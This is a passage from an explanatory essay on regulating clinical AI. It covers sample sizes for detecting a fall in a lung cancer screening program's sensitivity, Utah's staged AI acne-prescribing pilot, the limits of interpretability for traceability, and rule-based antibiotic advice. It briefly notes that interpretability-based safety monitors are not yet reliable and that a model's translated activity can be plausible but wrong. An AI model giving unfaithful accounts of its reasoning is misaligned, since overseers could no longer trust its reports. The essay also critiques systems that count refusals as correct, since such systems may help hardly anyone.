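The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms. The test is one-sided because the hospitals are looking only for a fall. The 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. If 2% of patients have cancer, a sample needs about 12,500 patients to include 250 with cancer.

| Patients screened a year | Cancers a year | Time needed |
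|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (25 small hospitals together) | 1,000 | 3 months |
| 12,500 (a large hospital) | 250 | 1 year |
| 2,000 (a small hospital) | 40 | Over 6 years |

The small hospital would probably have replaced the program before it had its answer. It could instead use a cruder alarm, investigating if the program missed eight or more of the 40 cancers in a year. That alarm would go off by chance in about 4% of years. It would have a 24% chance of detecting a fall to 85% and an 82% chance of detecting a fall to 75%. A small hospital can therefore usually notice a severe fall within a year, but not a gradual decline.

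As with the feeding-tube software, pooled results can hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity dropped to 60% at one of the 25 hospitals, the pooled figure would fall only from 90% to 88.8%, but that hospital's missed cases would rise from about four a year to 16. Regulators who leave monitoring to each hospital will get very little evidence from the small ones.

The calculation also assumes that someone finds out about the missed cancers. Radiologists read only the flagged scans, so the hospital may learn of a missed cancer only when the patient returns with symptoms a year later. Radiologists could also read some unflagged scans, but if the program also flags 10% of healthy patients, they would have to read about 440 to find one missed cancer. Counting flags takes much less work but is nearly useless here, because when sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, the share of patients the program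 flags falls only from 11.6% to 11.5%.

A small hospital can at least run the same set of old cancer scans through the program every month. A locked model should give the same answers each time, so any change points to a fault in the software or the image transfer. The check will not show whether the program can read images from a new scanner.

### Utah's first 500 patients

Regulators can also introduce a system gradually, with people checking less of its work as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after they are made, and from then on they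 check a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious error, the limit is about 0.6%. These results would rule out a system that is often wrong but provide little reassurance about rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 and a 61% chance of seeing none in 500.

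For acne this may be enough, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The list limits the harm from an error that the reviews miss, much like Rushby's proposal to specify the worst tolerable output. The same numbers would be far less convincing for Utah's other pilot, in which an AI renews nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. If 500 patients were spread evenly across those medicines, there would be two or three patients per medicine.

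The type of review matters as well as the number of reviews. As long as a physician must approve each prescription, they can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Once approval is no longer required, review can only measure errors and help correct them. A physician who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI may make the same mistake, such as taking another skin condition for acne. Following up with the patients a few weeks later would provide better evidence than a second opinion on the same record.

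The weekly sample has to be large enough to find serious errors quickly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contained a serious error, they would need about 15 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing one. It would also help to decide beforehand what result should bring back full review. Reaching the 500th patient does not show how well the system has performed.

### Interpretability and traceability

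All these methods treat the model largely as a closed box. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity represents. If they succeeded completely, an engineer might again be able to trace a requirement to the parts of the model that meet it.

The prospects for fully explaining learned networks have weakened. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from this goal and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is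 one laboratory's judgement, though it carries weight because the team had good reason to hope for a fuller explanation.

Aviation certifiers expect traceability in both directions, from requirements to implementation and back. Partial interpretability might help to trace a requirement forwards, for example by showing that the screening program responds to the shape of a shadow. But researchers would need a complete account of the network to show that every part of it traces back to a requirement, and such an account has proved difficult to produce.

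Regulators could still use findings from these tools. If researchers discovered that the program was responding to a label that one hospital prints on its scans, they could cover the label and see whether the answers changed. A change would be good evidence of a fault. Finding no such shortcut would be much weaker evidence that none existed. A text translation of a model's activity also needs testing, because it could be as plausible and as wrong as a post-hoc explanation. Researchers could test it with planted hints, as they did with models' written reasoning.

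### Where rules are enough

This kind of evidence is unnecessary for tasks that a short set of rules can handle. A dosing rule with eight yes-or-no inputs has 256 possible cases, and a pharmacist who spent two minutes on each could check them all in about nine hours. Nobody could check every possible input to a learned model that takes images or free text.

Gárate and colleagues recommend deterministic rules for antibiotic advice when clinicians have an agreed guideline, when someone must be able to justify each recommendation, when a wrong extrapolation would be worse than no answer, and when experts are available to maintain the rules. They consider machine learning more suitable when good policies are hard to define and outcome data are plentiful. In their design, a separate layer of rules can block a recommendation, such as one for a broad-spectrum antibiotic without a stated justification.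 The system then gives no advice and records why.

Gárate and colleagues count a justified refusal as a correct output. This is sensible, but a system could then follow its specification perfectly and help hardly anyone. Hospitals should therefore also check how many patients get an answer, which the framework reports separately. They also have to keep the rules up to date, because when bacteria become resistant to a drug, a fixed rule will keep recommending it until an expert notices.

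Nobody could list every case for the lung cancer program this way, but the hospitals could still set simple rules for its use. One rule could send every scan from an unlisted type of machine straight to a radiologist, and a technician could test that rule in an afternoon.
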